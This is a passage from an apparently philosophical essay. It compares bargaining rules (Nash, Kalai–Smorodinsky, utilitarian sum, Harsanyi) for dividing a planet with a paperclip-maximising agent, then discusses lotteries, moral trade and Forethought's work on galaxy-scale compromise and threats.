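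The condition about lost options is the most disputed of the four. Suppose humans could live on only a third of the planet. Nash's rule would still give you a third, which is all you could use, while Clippy would have given up a third of what it could have hoped for. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. Under their rule, each party gets the same fraction of the most it could gain from any agreement the other would accept. If the whole planet is habitable, the most either of you could gain is 1, so the rule requires that √x = 1 − x, which gives you about 38% of the land. If only a third were habitable, you would get about 21%.

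An observer could also choose the division with the largest sum of utilities. This rule counts a unit of utility equally, whoever has it. The sum is √x + 1 − x, and its slope, 1/(2√x) − 1, is zero when √x = 1/2, so you get a quarter of the planet. Beyond that, another acre would add more to Clippy's utility than to yours.

| Rule | Your share | Your utility | Clippy's utility | What it treats equally |
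| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal split | 50% | 0.71 | 0.50 | Claims to land |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 38% | 0.62 | 0.62 | Fractions of each party's best outcome |
| Nash | 33% | 0.58 | 0.67 | Bargaining positions |
| Largest sum | 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 | Units of utility |

All these rules except the equal split give Clippy more land than you, because you get so much out of a small share. If your utility were also proportional to area, Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would each give you half, so under Nash's rule you lose a sixth of the planet by being easier to satisfy. You could object that a fair rule should not penalise you for that, while Clippy could object that an equal split gives you 71% of what you want but Clippy only 50% of what it wants.

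Neither complaint depends on cities being better than wire, so a mediator who is neutral between goals can consider both. But being neutral isn't enough to decide which one to accept. All four divisions are even-handed in some respect, and your share under them ranges from a quarter to a half of the planet.

### An equal chance of being either side

John Harsanyi's impartial observer chooses the division with the best prospects for himself, as if he had an equal chance of being you or Clippy, so he can't favour his own side. If he accepts the utilities above as they stand, his expected utility is half of √x plus half of 1 − x. This is largest when the sum of the two utilities is largest, so he gives you a quarter of the planet.

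But he has no good reason to accept the utilities as they stand. If we doubled your utility for every outcome, you would still make all the same choices, so he can't work out from your choices which scale is right. The sum would then be 2√x + 1 − x. Its slope, 1/√x − 1, is positive until x reaches 1, so he would give you the whole planet. If he gives your utility a weight of w and Clippy's a weight of 1, your share is w²/4 until w reaches 2, after which you get everything. Doubling your utility doesn't change the division under Nash's rule or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Under Nash's rule, it doubles every product, so the same division still has the largest one. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, it doesn't change what fraction of your best outcome's utility each division gives you.

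Shulman and Bostrom note that Harsanyi proved that a weighted sum of utilities is optimal under certain assumptions, but that his theorem doesn't determine the weights. To choose them, the observer has to compare being you on a planet full of cities with being Clippy on a planet full of paperclips. Like the benevolent observer, he may reach opposite verdicts depending on what, if anything, he thinks Clippy feels.

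Some philosophers try to avoid such judgements by giving every agent an "equal say", based only on the structure of its preferences. However, methods that each give you and Clippy an equal say in some sense can divide the planet differently. If the observer sets each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, as in the example, you get 25%. If he instead treats every division as equally likely and scales the two utilities to have the same variance, your utility gets about 1.22 times the weight of Clippy's, and you get 37.5%.

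Shulman and Bostrom object that methods of this kind may give a thermostat as much say as a complex mind. The methods also leave out the emotional signs we ordinarily use to judge how badly someone wants something. And powerful agents may refuse to cooperate on terms that give them no more weight than the powerless.

### If the talks fail

Suppose Clippy is much stronger than you. A war would still leave you with nothing, but Clippy would end up with a utility of 0.5. The product of your gains is now √x(0.5 − x), which is largest when 0.5 − x = 2x, so Nash's rule gives you only 1/6 of the planet. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives you about 19%. Clippy would have no reason to agree to an equal split, because that would give it exactly what it expects from fighting. The largest-sum rule still gives you 25%, because it doesn't depend on what would happen without an agreement.

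Your share under Nash's rule has halved, although the planet and what each of you wants haven't changed. The rule still treats your bargaining positions symmetrically, but it measures each party's gain from what that party could get by force. Shulman and Bostrom warn that basing shares on bargaining power comes "perilously close" to the idea that might makes right. They add that this approach gives no guidance to a party who wants to help the vulnerable regardless of what they can offer in return.

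Nash's 1950 bargaining theory covered only cases in which neither person could affect the other without the other's consent, which excludes war. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to situations where threats can play a role.

The observer could instead ignore the actual balance of power, divide the planet as though a war would leave you both with nothing, and recommend that you get a third. Clippy would still have a reason to accept, since its utility would be 0.67 rather than the 0.5 it expects from a war. If it expected 0.7 from a war, however, it would refuse. The observer would then have to choose between the division he thought was fair and one that both of you would accept.

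### When half is worthless

Suppose instead that having only part of the planet would be no use to either of you, perhaps because your civilisation and Clippy's factory would each need all of its energy to work at all. The observer could treat you alike by leaving the planet empty, but then you would both get nothing. A lottery is the only even-handed option that gives either of you a chance of getting anything. Nash allowed for this when he wrote that a fair bargain might be an agreement to use "a probability method" to decide who gains.

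If p is your chance of winning, your expected utility is p and Clippy's is 1 − p. Their product is largest when p is 1/2, so Nash's rule selects a fair coin toss, as does the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The sum is 1 whatever p is, so an observer who cares only about the sum would be indifferent between tossing the coin and simply giving Clippy the planet. If a war would leave Clippy with 0.5 and you with 0, Nash's rule gives you a one-in-four chance of winning.

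A lottery is a bad idea when both sides can use part of the planet. In the original example, a coin toss for the whole planet gives each of you an expected utility of 0.5. If you instead took any share between a quarter and a half, at least one of you would be better off than with the coin toss, and neither would be worse off. A coin toss makes more sense for Enoch's two friends, who can't easily fit both tennis and a film into one afternoon.

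*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two people with different moral projects for a Sunday afternoon. They would achieve much more by working together, but each would slightly prefer working alone to joining the other's project. They can take turns if they face this choice every week. If they face it only once, they can toss a coin or use a lottery with unequal chances, and both may prefer the gamble to working alone. They can do even better with a side payment, in which the person whose project they choose gives some of the money she had set aside for charity to a cause the other prefers. Similarly, whoever wins the planet might help the loser settle the next one.

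### Trade between value systems

Ord uses "moral trade" for exchanges that are possible because the parties have different moral views. For example, Victoria cares a great deal about farm animals, and Paul cares about global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian, and each thinks the world is better as a result. Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade. Rebecca and Christopher are each about to give $1,000 to opposing campaigns on gun control, but they agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support.

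Ord thinks it makes no difference to such trades whether moral disagreements are more like conflicts of belief or of desire. An observer can therefore recommend a trade without deciding whether moral realism is true. A realist who is certain that Clippy is wrong about paperclips can still trade with it if the deal produces more of what he thinks is good.

Suppose half the planet is fertile and the other half is rich in iron. The fertile half would give you 90% of what you want and the iron-rich half 10%, and the reverse is true for Clippy. If you split each half equally, you each get 50% of what you want. If you take the fertile half and Clippy takes the iron-rich half, you each get 90%.

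Ord points out, though, that each party needs to know that the other is keeping the bargain and would not have done the same thing without it. Otherwise, you might give Clippy something in return for sparing a forest that it never meant to cut down.

### Dividing galaxies

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI may shape the long-term future, gives an optimistic example of such a trade on a much larger scale in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Suppose most people would be satisfied with a fairly conventional utopia, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

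Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar proposal for humans living alongside digital minds that get far more well-being than people do from the same resources. If humans got 0.01% of resources and the digital minds got the rest, a total utilitarian would think the result about 99.99% as good as giving everything to the digital minds. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything, because even 0.01% would make them astronomically rich.

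Such compromises work only if one side's returns diminish very quickly. With the square-root utility from the planet example, 0.01% of the resources would give you only 1% of what you want. Carlsmith's remark about catastrophic waste suggests he would not be content with one comfortable galaxy either. If you and Clippy both always want more, there is less room for a bargain that satisfies you both.

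Forethought's 2025 essay reaches a similar conclusion about value systems whose returns never diminish. Two such systems can gain much from trade only if the same resources can serve both at once. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might create a society whose members are very blissful and very wise. But even if you built your cities out of paperclips, Clippy would object to any material used for windows or ovens that could have become more paperclips. Parties with similar values may gain less from trade than parties with very different ones. Two people who care about worship but believe in different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

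Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) sets a limit on what two such parties can gain from trade. If each controls one galaxy and values resources in proportion to their amount, trade can at most double what each gets. To come close to that, they would have to make both galaxies almost ideal by both parties' standards, which is seldom possible.

Much larger gains are possible when many parties share a goal. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and each cares a thousand times more about a private project than about a good they all value, such as a flourishing civilisation. Acting separately, they will all spend everything on their private projects. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as one galaxy could provide, and is a thousand times better off by their own standards. But each would prefer to continue their own project while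 the others switch, so they need a government or some other way to prevent free-riding.

This could help the human groups whose values drift apart on reflection, as long as they still share some goal. It can't help you and Clippy, because there is nothing you both value for its own sake.

Even when a good bargain exists, the parties may not reach it. The 2025 Forethought essay notes that the result of Nash bargaining depends on when the parties bargain, as well as on who has power and what happens without a deal. People who are still fairly poor may be satisfied with goods that quickly lose value to them as they get more, which leaves plenty for others. Once they are rich, their only remaining wants may be ones that never diminish, and a deal that would once have pleased everybody may no longer be possible.

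Threats can also leave you worse off than if you had nobody to bargain with. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her some of his resources. Clippy could do the same to you by threatening to fill the planet with creatures in pain. Suppose that outcome would be as bad for you, compared with getting nothing, as getting a quarter of the planet would be good. If Clippy would still get nothing without a deal, Nash's rule now maximises (√x + 0.5)(1 − x), and your share falls from 33% to about 19%. You would lose that land because you care about suffering and Clippy doesn't, even if Clippy never hurt anyone.

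An observer could divide the planet as if Clippy had never made such threats. He would have to distinguish a threat from an ordinary refusal to trade and find a way to enforce that distinction. Forethought doubts that every party would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, since an agent that cares about very little has a lot to gain from making them.
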